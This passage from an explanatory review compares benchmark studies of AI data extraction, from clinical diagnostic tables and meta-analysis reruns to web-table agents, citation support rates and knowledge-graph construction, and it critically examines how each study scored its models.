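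The 2026 protocol describes a similar comparison on 100 trials with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, again paired with a human checker. The adjudicator will look only at entries on which the two teams differ, so a mistake both teams make will count as correct.

### Models working alone

Two-by-two tables are good for checking unassisted extraction because every cell is a whole number that is either right or wrong. Each table counts patients by test result and true diagnosis, as true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. In *End-to-End Reliability of Automated Systems for Diagnostic Evidence Extraction*, Kravchuk, Rodas Garzaro and colleagues asked four systems to extract these tables from eight papers on detecting bladder cancer in urine. Each paper could supply one table for Uromonitor, a test for mutations, and one for cytology, the examination of cells under a microscope.

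Eleven of the sixteen tables could be completed from the papers. For the other five, the right answer was "Not derivable", which works like a null for the whole table. Each system processed the full set 20 times with the same prompt, and four clinical raters each did the task once.

| Extractor | Completable tables with all four cells right | Other tables correctly declined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 214 of 220 | 99 of 100 |
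| MedNuggetizer | 213 of 220 | 100 of 100 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 208 of 220 | 100 of 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 201 of 220 | 100 of 100 |
| Four clinical raters | 23 of 44 | 17 of 20 |

Three of the systems were right in at least 95% of all attempts, and Gemini was right in 94%. The raters got 40 of 64 right, or 63%. One of the systems, MedNuggetizer (Donabauer, 2025), extracts the same facts several times and groups the answers. Its developers include several of the benchmark's authors.

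The systems invented a table once in 400 opportunities. This fits Usman's finding that a model such as GPT-5.5 rarely makes things up when the format has an option for missing answers.

These high scores come from only eight papers. Twenty runs over the same papers mostly measure a system's consistency, and other papers could be harder. Of the systems' 44 failures on completable tables, 28 came from a single paper. For that paper's cytology table, a wrong extraction changed the positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct) by as much as 25 percentage points, while overall accuracy changed by less than four. In the other papers, failed runs did not change any of the diagnostic statistics, which suggests that the systems had declined to fill in tables they could have completed.

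The most accurate rater got 14 of 16 tables right in 145 minutes, while the other three got eight to ten right in 28 to 42 minutes, so working quickly may explain part of the gap. All four raters got two tables wrong that the systems almost never missed. Either those papers contain something that misleads human readers, or the answer key depends on a convention that the raters did not share.

Data extraction in real reviews is also more thorough than one hurried reader's work. *Diagnostic Performance and Clinical Utility of the Uromonitor® Molecular Urine Assay*, a systematic review of the same test, had two people extract the data separately and settle their differences by consensus. When counts were incomplete, the reviewers wrote to the papers' authors, and one research group sent extra data. A model that has only the PDF can at best return null for those missing counts.

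Companies that sell review software report good results too. Elicit advertises a hallucination rate of 1.0% over 5,100 data points in a randomised trial, and says this matched experienced reviewers. A hallucination rate doesn't count omissions, which were the most common error in the study by Gartlehner and colleagues. Elicit also advertises 96% accuracy, but that figure covers descriptions of methods, participants and interventions, not the outcome numbers used in a meta-analysis.

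### Why accuracy ranges from 28% to 98%

Other tests of unassisted models have found much lower accuracy, and the age of the models explains only part of the difference. In mid-2024, Oami, Okada and colleagues ran three models on 36 sepsis studies (*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, 2026). They separated background facts, such as the study's design and participants, from outcomes, such as deaths.

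| Model | Background entries without error (%) | Outcome entries without error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2 | 27.8 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 |

Between 73% and 93% of the outcome errors were omissions, depending on the model. The marking was also more lenient for background entries, which passed if about 80% of their information was right, than for outcome numbers, which had to be exact. The gap would probably have been smaller if both had been held to the same standard.

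Outcomes are sometimes the easier part. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the even older Claude 2 got 94.8% of entries right, and it copied the number of patients with an event correctly all 57 times in each arm. But it found the number of people excluded before the trial began in only two of 22 cases, and the number assessed for eligibility in four of 22. Participant numbers accounted for 79 of its 98 errors. Papers often imply these figures without stating them, and Liu and colleagues attribute 62% of the errors to a failure to infer such a number. Nearly three quarters of the entries described outcomes and results, which were mostly easy in these trials, so the overall score is a poor guide to how the model did on participant numbers. The researchers had refined their prompt on three other trials until Claude made no mistakes on them.

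Cost data are harder still to extract. Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), from the drug company Astellas and a research consultancy, tested a commercial platform on studies of what metastatic pancreatic cancer costs to treat. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (health economics and outcomes research), reports that on average 72.9% of the platform's entries were correct and that it made at least one error on every study.

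The platform extracted similar shares of costs (65.8%) and patient characteristics (67.3%) correctly, but the kind of error differed. For costs, 25.4% of entries were incorrect. For patient characteristics, only 8.9% were incorrect, but 17.9% were missing. A cost is tied to a currency, a year and a period of treatment, so the model can pick up a real but unsuitable number in several ways. A patient characteristic is more likely to be overlooked in a dense table. The platform's output contained no invented data, so nearly all of these errors involved information that was in the papers.

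The answer key is another source of variation. The two reviewers who marked the sepsis test agreed only 76% of the time on whether one of ChatGPT-4o's outcome entries was an error. They also corrected any mistakes they found in the human-made key. In the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, the human-only process had a recall of 86.5%, so an uncorrected key made in the same way could lack more than a tenth of what the papers contain. A model that found the missing facts would then appear to have invented them. Such errors in the key also weaken any statistical guarantee calculated from it.

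Changing the prompt generally made little difference. Oami and colleagues tried telling the models to think step by step and, separately, to review and improve their first answer. For background facts, the average score changed by at most 3.4 points. The exception was Gemini's score on outcomes, which rose from 27.8% to 63.0% when the model reviewed its answer. That increase is uncertain because the models' outcome entries matched only 45% to 66% of the time when the team repeated the whole extraction weeks later.

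The prompt's rules on which numbers are allowed seem to matter more than its instructions on how to reason. Kravchuk and colleagues' main prompt allowed only numbers stated explicitly in the paper. In a second experiment, they let ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini calculate missing cells from reported percentages, under fixed rules. All three models then got every completable table right in three runs each. But they also produced numbers in 22 of 36 attempts on tables that the team considered too ambiguous to complete, and five of those reconstructions were internally inconsistent. The looser prompt removed omissions but added numbers that nobody can verify against the paper.

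### The right number in the wrong place

A binding error is a correct number attached to the wrong arm, outcome or time point. It is a kind of wrong value, like the pre-tax total in the invoice example.

In the thrombectomy review, for example, the reviewers wanted deaths from any cause within 90 days. For SELECT2, the general-purpose agent OpenHands instead returned deaths in hospital, 42 of 178 and 44 of 174. The correct figures are the 68 of 177 and 71 of 171 given earlier.

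| | In-hospital deaths | Deaths within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Thrombectomy arm | 42 of 178 (23.6%) | 68 of 177 (38.4%) |
| Medical treatment only | 44 of 174 (25.3%) | 71 of 171 (41.5%) |
| Risk ratio | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Difference in risk (percentage points) | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Weight in a simple meta-analysis (1/v) | 28 | 58 |

The risk ratio hardly changes, so a reviewer who looks only at that would miss the error. But the wrong counts halve the trial's weight, which gives the other trials more influence on the pooled result. They also reduce the trial's apparent benefit, measured as deaths avoided per hundred patients, to a little over half its true value. All four numbers appear in the paper, so a reviewer who compared them with it would catch the mistake only by also checking the time point.

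In *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, Tan and D'Souza (2026) measured how performance falls as a model has to keep more facts together. They tested GPT-5.2 and the open-weight Qwen3-VL, both without tools, on 52 papers from five fields, including medicine, agriculture and civil engineering. The scores below are F1 averaged over both models and over two set-ups, in which the model received either one paper at a time or all the papers in a field at once.

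| What the model must extract | F1 |
|---|---|
| Country of the study | 0.72 |
| Sample size | 0.70 |
| Cause and outcome variables, as a pair | 0.26 |
| The pair with its statistical method | 0.21 |
| The pair with its method, conditions and effect size | 0.00 |

In the tasks that asked for pairs of variables, 15.5% of the incorrect records (688 of 4,430) had the right two variables with their roles reversed. This error matters for a regression slope but not for a correlation, such as one between compassion and burnout, which is the same in either direction. In the two hardest tasks, when the models were given one paper at a time, 21.6% of the incorrect records (518 of 2,403) had a real pair of variables with a method, condition or effect size from a different analysis in the same paper. This was most common in papers that reuse the same variables in several tables.

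The zero in the last row is hard to believe. For the same task, Tan and D'Souza report that the models found 45% of the records in papers with up to five records, and 32% in papers with more than thirty. With recall that high, F1 could be 0.00 only if more than 99% of the returned records were wrong, so the two sets of figures were probably scored differently. A single annotator also made the answer key, and nobody checked it independently. The steep drop from single facts to pairs is more credible because it appears in both models.

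One way to reduce binding errors is to specify exactly which result is wanted before the model starts looking. Xie and colleagues' system, MetaRigor, defines each target by its comparison, population, outcome, time point and type of analysis, and rejects candidates that don't match. It scored an F1 of 86.3% for delivering complete results, against 84.6% for OpenAI's Codex and 74.9% for OpenHands. Without the written task definitions, its score fell to 81.6%. The definitions seem to help, but the lead over Codex is small, and the team was testing its own system. Another system, Manalyzer, had a precision of 98.4% but a recall of 32.3%, so it avoided most errors by leaving out about two thirds of the results.

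### A published meta-analysis, run again

Reviewers care about individual extraction errors because they can affect a review's conclusion. Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* They had language models redo the data extraction for a 2015 meta-analysis by Yu and colleagues on intercropping, the practice of growing two crops together, then fitted the same statistical model to the new data. The new results mostly matched the direction of the original finding but not its size.

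The original analysis asked whether intercropping uses land better when the two crops grow at different times. It measured land use with the land-equivalent ratio, which adds up each crop's yield in the shared field as a fraction of its yield when grown alone:

LER = (yield of crop 1 shared / alone) + (yield of crop 2 shared / alone).

If each crop yields 60% of what it would alone, the ratio is 1.2, and separate fields would need 20% more land to produce the same harvest. The second measure, temporal niche differentiation, is the share of the whole growing period in which the two crops do not overlap, from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for none. Across the 90 papers that Lu and colleagues could use, the human-extracted data gave a slope of 0.290 (95% confidence interval 0.166 to 0.413), so the land-equivalent ratio rises by about 0.03 for each 0.1 increase in temporal niche differentiation.

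Each record in this task has 42 fields and may combine a sowing date from the text, a yield from a nested table and a unit from a footnote. The reviewer must also match each mixture with the right pair of single-crop plots, so binding errors are easy to make. Lu and colleagues ran six open-weight models in three ways: a single prompt, a two-step workflow that first marked the relevant passages, and a team of agents. They scored the results with a variant of F1 that gives partial credit for near matches.

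The single prompt did best for all six models, but its highest average score was only 0.577. Part of its lead came from missing outputs, which counted as full sets of omissions, and each request had a three-minute limit. On papers for which all three methods returned something, the single prompt still did best for four of the six models. The other methods' extra steps gave the models more chances to lose context or duplicate records. In one case, the agents returned fifteen records for a paper that had two.

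With data from the single prompt, all six models gave a positive slope, and five of the six were statistically significant, so a reader would still have concluded that separating the crops in time helps. But the slopes were generally steeper than the original. Random mistakes in the dates would tend to flatten the slope, so the cause was probably more systematic. Selection is one possible cause. The analysis could use a record only if the model had found both measures or supplied the data to calculate them, and papers that state these measures clearly may differ from the rest.

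A plausible answer isn't evidence of good data. Qwen3.6-27B came closest to the human slope, nearly matching it at 0.295, but it returned no records for 42 of the 90 papers, and its confidence interval included zero. The human slope also depends on which papers are included. It was about 0.211 on all 100 papers in the original study, so dropping ten of them raised it by more than a third.

The rerun also relied on the original dataset, which a new review would not have. Before fitting the model, Lu and colleagues matched each extracted record to one in the original, using the experimental design but not the results, and also took the grouping of records into experiments from it. Without that matching, any duplicated or invented records would go into the analysis with the rest.

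## Web pages: tables of facts and the sources cited for them

Unlike a reviewer copying figures from trial reports, who starts with the right papers, a web extractor often has to find its sources as well as read them, and the pages can change after it reads them. Extracted lists that stop early are a bigger problem than in long business documents, because one list may span dozens of web pages. Web extraction also produces errors that rarely occur with a single invoice, such as citing a page that does not state the fact or correctly copying a fact from an outdated page.

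### One page in three formats

Browsers receive a web page as HTML, a text format that uses tags to mark headings, lists, links and so on. The tags nest inside one another, so every page is a tree. Here is a small part of an invented page from Harrow & Lint's online shop:

```
<ul>
  <li><span>Oak bench</span><span>£310</span></li>
  <li><span>Ash stool</span><span>£85</span></li>
</ul>
```

A real web page surrounds a list of facts with menus, styling and scripts, which often make the page too long for a model to process. Most systems therefore convert the page first. The simplest conversion keeps only the visible text, which is short but can lose track of which facts belong together, such as which price goes with which size of bench.

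In *NEXT-EVAL*, Kim, Kim and Jeong (2025), who work for a company called Wordbricks, compared three conversions that keep more of the structure. They saved copies of 164 popular pages from sites such as shops, job boards, news outlets and government portals. The pages held 12,278 records, where a record is one repeated unit on the page, such as a product with its name and price.

The first format, slimmed HTML, keeps the tags and throws away their attributes, which mostly control styling. Nested JSON holds the same tree in JSON form. Flat JSON gives up the tree and lists every piece of text next to its address:

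```
"/ul/li[1]/span[1]": "Oak bench"
"/ul/li[1]/span[2]": "£310"
"/ul/li[2]/span[1]": "Ash stool"
"/ul/li[2]/span[2]": "£85"
```

These addresses are called XPaths. The last one leads to the second span inside the second item of the list.

For each record, the model, an early version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to return only the addresses of the elements that make it up, not their text. The right answer for the bench is the first two addresses above. The score for a record is the number of addresses that the model's answer and the answer key share, divided by the number that appear in either. If the model returned the bench's name with the stool's price, the score would be 1/3. Precision averages these scores over the records the model returned, and recall averages them over the records in the key.

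| Input | Tokens per page | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Pages with a record that points nowhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slimmed HTML | 86,084 | 12.2 | 9.7 | 10.1 | 150 of 164 |
| Nested JSON | 34,107 | 49.3 | 38.0 | 40.5 | 98 of 164 |
| Flat JSON | 116,698 | 99.4 | 93.9 | 95.7 | 5 of 164 |
| 2003 algorithm, no language model | – | 7.5 | 15.9 | 8.3 | 0 of 164 |

The team calls the last column, as a share of all pages, the hallucination rate. For slimmed HTML it is 0.91, meaning that on 150 pages the model returned at least one record whose addresses matched nothing on the page. It does not mean that 91% of answers were made up, because the average page has 75 records and a page counts the same whether one of them is bad or all are.

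Most of these "hallucinations" are probably counting errors. Slimmed HTML doesn't number its items, so to write the address of the 37th product, the model has to count to 37 correctly. In flat JSON, the address appears beside the text, and the model only has to copy it. The 10% score is therefore good evidence that a model should not have to work out addresses, but weak evidence about how well it would do if it returned only the text, such as "Oak bench, £310". Flat JSON does, however, take more than three times as many tokens as nested JSON.

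The study used only one model, which Google has since replaced. Language models also drafted the answer key before people corrected it, which may have biased the key towards records that a language model would find.

### Why an address is easier to check than a value

If a model returns "£295" as the price of a bench, a program can search the page for that string, but prices repeat and formats vary. If the model instead returns the address of the page element containing the price, the program can look up that element and copy its text, so the model cannot change a digit. If no such element exists, the program rejects the answer. This grounds the answer more exactly than the page numbers and boxes that business extraction tools return.

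Checking that a cited address exists catches only invented addresses. If a model attaches the stool's price to the bench, the price's address still exists, so the error passes the check. The 2003 algorithm in the table can only choose addresses that exist, but it still got almost everything wrong because it picked out the wrong groups of elements.

Calculated values, such as a price converted into dollars, have no address. An address is valid only for the saved copy of the page. If Harrow & Lint adds a new product at the top of the list, every address below it shifts by one, and the oak bench's old address leads to something else.

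### Lists that run over many pages

*WebLists* (Bohra, Saroyan and colleagues, 2025) tested extraction on live websites, where a list may continue behind a "next" button or appear only after the visitor sets a filter. Most of the team worked at Bardeen, which sells web automation, and the tasks came from its customers' work. The systems had to collect all the job postings, the postings for one category or location, the blog posts, and the customer testimonials from the website of each of 50 cloud software companies.

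Live sites change, so a fixed answer key would soon be wrong. Bohra and colleagues wrote a script for each task and site and ran it just before each test to produce a new key, limited to five pages of results.

| System | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Recall, all job postings (%) | Correct on question answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (model with a search index) | 19.6 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 42 |
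| Agent-E (browser agent) | 44.3 | 12.1 | 17.3 | 58 |
| Wilbur (browser agent) | 82.0 | 30.5 | 18.7 | 56 |
| BardeenAgent | 72.5 | 66.2 | 86.8 | 60 |

A browser agent is a model that clicks, scrolls and types in a web browser, one action at a time. The three in the table answered questions about equally well, so an ordinary question-answering test would not have revealed their fivefold gap in recall.

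On the full lists of job postings, Wilbur's precision was 95%, but it returned fewer than a fifth of the postings. On the filtered postings, where the lists average about 22 rows instead of 110, its recall was 62.5%. The length of the list seems to matter more than the difficulty of reading it. Bohra and colleagues point out that models can read far more text than they can write at once, so an agent has to collect a long list in pieces, and at each step it may stop too early.

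BardeenAgent avoids this by extracting only the first item. It records the steps it took, turns them into a program, and runs the program over every item and every page of results, so a longer list needs no more decisions from the model. However, a mistake in the program also repeats across the list. If its rule for recognising an item is too broad, it collects menu links and other clutter with the data, which is why its precision is lower than Wilbur's.

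Perplexity worked from an index of pages collected in advance. The index could not contain lists that appear only after someone sets a filter, and Perplexity's recall on tasks that needed those lists was 0.2%. Bohra and colleagues also blame outdated pages in the index for some of Perplexity's wrong rows.

The team built the winning system itself, and all the agents used models from early 2025. The scoring matched rows on a single column, chosen for each agent to give it the best result. So these figures measure missing and extra rows, and a row with the right link but the wrong job title could still count as correct.

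### Filling a table from the open web

In *WebLists* the agent knows which site to visit, but in *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) it has to choose the sites itself. The ByteDance team wrote 200 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, whose answers are tables. One question asks for every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue. The correct table has 533 rows and 2,665 cells.

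The questions started as real user requests. The team dropped any question that a model could answer from memory, and any that a person could answer in less than ten minutes or with fewer than ten web pages. On a sample of 100 questions, people took 2 hours and 20 minutes on average and consulted 44 pages.

Agents' tables are scored in three ways. Item F1 scores each cell separately, and row F1 counts a row as correct only if all its cells are right. The success rate, the web equivalent of the perfect-document rate, is the share of tables that match the answer key completely.

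| WideSearch, 2025 | Item F1 (%) | Row F1 (%) | Whole tables right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, working alone | 52.6 | 34.0 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI o3, with helper agents | 57.3 | 37.8 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with helper agents | 62.2 | 38.5 | 3.6 |
| One person | 82.4 | 69.2 | 20.0 |

In the helper-agent setup, one model splits up the question and gives the parts to others, which search in parallel. This raised cell and row scores for every model. The human figures come from ten people who each answered two questions, with any tools and as much time as they wanted. Only four of their 20 tables were perfect.

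The gap between accuracy on cells and accuracy on whole tables persists when a model gets many more attempts. Wong and colleagues had the open-weight model Kimi K2 attempt each question 128 times and kept the best attempt. Item F1 rose to nearly 80%, but Kimi K2 got fewer than 20% of the tables completely right even once. Results in practice would be worse, because picking the best attempt requires the answer key.

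This is partly because the measure is harsh. The average table has well over a thousand cells, and a single error in the answer key or the scoring can cause a perfect answer to fail. The automatic scorer agreed with human markers on about 98% of cells, which is good for an F1 score but less adequate for an all-or-nothing test.

Every system missed facts it should have found, with recall well below precision. Sometimes the agent split the question badly. For example, one question asks for the entry requirements of eight American and eight Australian universities, and an agent that plans searches only for the American ones will miss the rest. Some agents gave up after one failed search. Others misread the right page, or took a correct fact from a source about something else. When a search found nothing, some answered from memory, and those answers could be false.

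### How far the scores have risen

Agents have improved a lot since then. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several Chinese universities, gives WideSearch scores of 86.3 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 84.0 for Claude Opus 5 and 83.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are most likely item F1 scores, which measure accuracy on individual cells, since no system has come close to them on whole tables. If so, the best agents now fill in cells about as well as human testers working alone did in 2025.

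Complete rows are harder to extract than single items. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) describes a system that keeps a running map of empty cells and sends agents out to fill them. With the Chinese model GLM-5, it reached an item F1 of 80.3% and a row F1 of 56.5%, taking the best of three attempts. The paper also compares it with five other ways of organising the same model. Precision was between 78% and 84% for all six systems, and recall ranged from 70% to 80%. The map of empty cells raised recall by 5.5 points over the next best system, while precision barely changed. Tracking missing values evidently helps agents find them but does little to reduce wrong ones.

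The gap between scores for parts of a table and scores for whole tables is clearest in *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a Korean version with 228 tables. GPT-5.5 scored 92.8% on item F1, which here measures whether the agent found the right members of the set, such as all the districts in an election. Its row F1 was 53.7%, and it got 44 of the 228 tables (19.3%) entirely right. An agent can list all 34 rows of an election table and still fail because one turnout figure or one winner's age is wrong.

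As in business documents, the errors must cluster, because independent errors at that rate would leave practically no 34-row table perfect.

The format in which the agent receives each page also affects the result. In *Web$hell*, a paper from Yonsei University, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna pages on which each piece of information keeps its label and links to related parts of the page. Its item F1 on WideSearch was 78.2%, against 74.5% with cleaned text. In one task about season awards in five football leagues, the cleaned text included the words "Premier League" but had dropped the season's results, so the agent had to search again for information it had already downloaded.

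### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

These benchmarks all score the values in a table, but someone who wants to use a value will usually check its cited source. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), from the accounting firm PwC, tests how often sources support the claims they are cited for.

The team took 130 research questions from two existing benchmarks and had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. A program split each report into sentences and paired each one with the page it cited. The team then measured three things: whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether the page supported the specific facts in it. A program did the first check, and a language model judged the other two. These are seven of the models:

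| Model | Link works (%) | Page on topic (%) | Page supports the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B (open-weight) | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

Citations in GPT-5.4 reports almost always link to a working page about the right subject, but according to the judge, that page supports the sentence citing it less than half the time. The share of unsupported claims is more than twice as high for GPT-5.4 as for Claude Opus 4.5, though a reader who checks only that the links work and look relevant would notice little difference between them.

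The true rates of misattribution are probably lower than the table suggests, because the judge counted a claim as unsupported whenever it was uncertain. Other research suggests that such judges can be very strict. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave ChatGPT-4o claims from computer science papers and the works those papers cited for them. The model never approved a wrong citation, but it recognised only 16% to 17% of the correct ones when it saw the cited work's abstract, and 36% to 38% when it saw the full text. These figures can't be used to correct the PwC results, because ChatGPT-4o is an old model and scientific citations often need background knowledge that web citations don't.

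The way the program pairs sentences with citations may also lower the scores. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in that passage that lacks its own. This is often what the writer meant, but a sentence that sums up several sources is then checked only against the last one.

The sample may also be smaller than it looks. The models produced cited reports for percentages of questions such as 83.3%, 93.3% and 96.7%, which fit a sample of 30 questions (or a multiple of 30) but cannot fit 130. The ranking of models with similar scores is therefore unreliable. The gap between links that work and claims that hold up is more reliable, because it is large for every model in the table and the same judge marked them all.

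### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also raised the agents' limit on tool calls (single actions such as running a search or opening a page) from 2 to 150. The share of citations that supported their claims fell for both models they tested.

| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
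| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The average fall is 42 percentage points. Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic, so the agents kept finding suitable pages. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the errors arise during writing, because a model that has read a hundred pages has many more chances to cite the wrong page for a fact.

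The reported percentages are consistent with small samples. GPT-5.4's 78.6% at two calls matches 11 citations out of 14, and Claude's figures at 50 calls match 30 supported claims out of 49. Differences of a few points between rows therefore mean little, and Claude's starting point of 80% might be based on only ten or fifteen citations. GPT-5.4's drop is too large to be chance. However, longer research may also produce reports with more sentences that draw on several pages, which the pairing rule penalises. That could explain some of the drop even if the model cites just as carefully.

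Agents need many searches to find all the rows of a table. An agent that stops after two calls will have well-supported citations but a mostly empty table.

### A correct number with the wrong source

A claim that fails the support check may still be true. Suppose an agent compiling a table of furniture suppliers reads in a trade directory that Harrow & Lint has 46 employees. It enters the figure, which is correct, and cites the company's "About us" page instead of the directory. The link works and the page is on topic, but it describes the workshop and gives no headcount.

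A clerk who checks the table opens the "About us" page, finds no number, and must either delete a correct value or search for it again. The clerk may even replace the correct value with a wrong one, as with the invoice total whose box was drawn around the VAT line.

Suppose the clerk leaves the figure of 46 unchanged. A year later the company employs 60 people and the directory has updated its entry. The buyer's software refreshes the table by rereading the page cited for each value. It rereads "About us", finds nothing that contradicts 46, and keeps the old figure. If the table had cited the directory, the software would have picked up the change.

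The same thing happens if the directory's publisher admits to a batch of errors. The buyer would want a list of every value that came from the directory, but this one would be missing. The buyer would also miscount the sources. If a second table gives 46 and correctly cites the directory, the company and the directory would seem to confirm the number independently, although both tables took it from the same directory entry.

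Readers can catch a wrong value by comparing it with its source. If the table cites the wrong source, that check no longer works, so errors are harder to find and correct values are more likely to be rejected.

### Faithful copies of untrue pages

Suppose a directory still lists a company as having 46 employees when it now has 60. If an agent enters 46 and cites the right page, the record is faithful, meaning that it matches its source, but it is untrue. If a model ignored the directory and wrote 60 from memory, the record would be true but not faithful.

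Benchmarks differ in whether they reward matching the source page or being factually correct. Suppose a page gives a value as 46, but the correct value is 60. Tests on documents compare a record with the page given to the model, so they would mark 46 correct and 60 wrong. *WideSearch* compares a table with facts that several people have checked across sources, so it would mark 60 correct. An extractor's score on an invoice test therefore doesn't show how often its web tables are true, even if it reads invoices and web pages equally well.

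*WideSearch* also avoids most of the problem of stale pages because it includes only facts that stay the same over time. *WebLists* uses live data but refreshes its answer key before each run. *LiveSearch* (2026), a test on financial questions, measures staleness more directly by pairing each question with a program that computes the right answer for a given date. One question asks for the latest closing share price of the carmaker Beijing Automotive. The answer for 14 September is wrong on the next two dates the team checked, so an agent that uses a page from 14 September on those dates would give a wrong answer even if it copied the price correctly.

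The best of six models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, answered 76.7% of the questions correctly using only web search, and GPT-6 Astra answered 74.5%. Some misses come from stale pages. Others occur because the questions ask for figures as financial professionals define them, and the open web often has a similar figure calculated differently.

Other pages are wrong from the start because of a typing error, a rumour or an old mistake copied from another site. Some also contain text meant to mislead models. When search results conflict, the agent has to decide which page to believe, and reading each page accurately isn't enough to settle that. *Web$hell* also tested GPT-5.6 Luna on SealQA, a set of questions that bring up conflicting search results. The model answered 72.0% correctly with the paper's interface and 66.5% with the best alternative.

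If one page in ten is wrong about the fact an agent wants, an extractor that copies 99% of values correctly would produce a table in which about 89% of the values are true. A perfect extractor would raise that to 90%. The remaining errors depend on which pages the agent chooses.

One partial remedy is to store the source and date with the value. Unlike "Harrow & Lint employs 46 people", the record "The trade directory gave 46 on 3 March 2026" stays true after the company hires someone. A later reader can also see how old the figure is and where to look for a newer one. The record still doesn't provide the current headcount to a program that needs it.

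## Knowledge graphs built from text

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Harrow & Lint, based in, Leeds). Programs can combine triples that share an entity to reach conclusions that appear in no document, so one wrong triple can lead to other errors. Language models can write these triples directly from text. Several studies find that most of the triples match the text, but few count the facts that the models miss. A triple can also match its sentence but leave out important information.

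### One sentence, six steps

Suppose a local newspaper prints this sentence:

> Harrow & Lint will supply Northgate School from May 2026 if the council approves its bid.

To add a fact to a graph, a system has to take six steps, either one by one or all at once. One is fitting the fact to the ontology, the graph's schema. The ontology defines the allowed types of entity and relation, and which entity types each relation can join.

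| Step | Correct result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Find the entities | Harrow & Lint, Northgate School, the council, the bid | The model skips the council |
| Resolve mentions | "its" is Harrow & Lint's, "the council" is Leeds City Council | The model gives the bid to the school |
| Link to existing entries | The Northgate School in Leeds | The model picks a namesake in York |
| Choose a relation | The company supplies the school | The model reverses the direction |
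| Fit the ontology | A dated, conditional agreement | A plain "supplies" |
| Merge with other documents | One node for "Harrow & Lint" and "Harrow & Lint Ltd" | Two nodes, or one node shared with another firm |

A model may lack the context it needs to work out what a mention refers to. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?*, gave models three sentences at a time, plus the three before them. That was enough to work out what "this association" meant in a paper on infants and television. If a newspaper article named a council only in its headline, a model working this way would probably miss the name.

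Linking results depend heavily on the program used. *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (2026) compared two programs that link medical exam questions to entries in UMLS, a large medical thesaurus. Switching programs could halve or double the number of linked entries. One program linked 116.5 entries per question, though the questions averaged only about 117 words and few of those words can be medical concepts.

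Models can choose strange relations between entities. In one of the 50 errors examined by hand in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026), a model made Salzburg a notable work of Mozart. Other errors occur when a model doesn't follow a dataset's conventions. In *Can Frontier LLMs Replace Annotators in Biomedical Text Mining?* (2025), a model labelled the relation between a heart drug and the arrhythmia it controls as a "positive correlation", but the dataset's guidelines call for "negative" because the drug reduces the disease.

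If each of the six steps succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, about 74% of facts would be extracted correctly. Combining steps may help. *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026) found that extracting whole triples directly worked slightly better than first finding the entities and then classifying their relations.

### The condition that a triple drops

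A newspaper reports that Harrow & Lint will supply Northgate School from May 2026 if Leeds City Council approves its bid. A triple has no place for the date or the condition, so the likely result is (Harrow & Lint, supplies, Northgate School), which the newspaper never reported. That triple is false until May 2026, and it remains false after that if the council rejects the bid. Adding (Leeds City Council, approves, bid) introduces a second error, because it records the approval as a fact.

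*VeriFact* (2025), which studied how language models break long texts into individual facts, found that models often omit words such as "afterward" and "due to", and so lose the relation between two events.

One remedy is a qualifier, an extra label attached to a triple. *Wikontic* (2025) prompts the model to extract qualifiers such as a date or a place, so "from May 2026" would fit. The approval condition is harder to handle, because a program that ignores qualifiers still treats the triple as a fact. A safer design makes the agreement an entity of its own, with a supplier, a customer, a start date and the status "awaiting approval". No triple then states that the company supplies the school. But the ontology's designers have to foresee the need to include agreements.

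### Extraction with a fixed ontology

Sbodio, Martínez Galindo and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials*, had to revise their ontology because physicists found that the first version could not express what they needed. The final version has 14 entity types and 38 relations and properties. The team, mostly from IBM and Spanish research institutes, then had six open-weight models turn passages from five physics papers into graphs. They tried 168 combinations of model and prompt on 111 test passages, each with a reference graph that experts had corrected.

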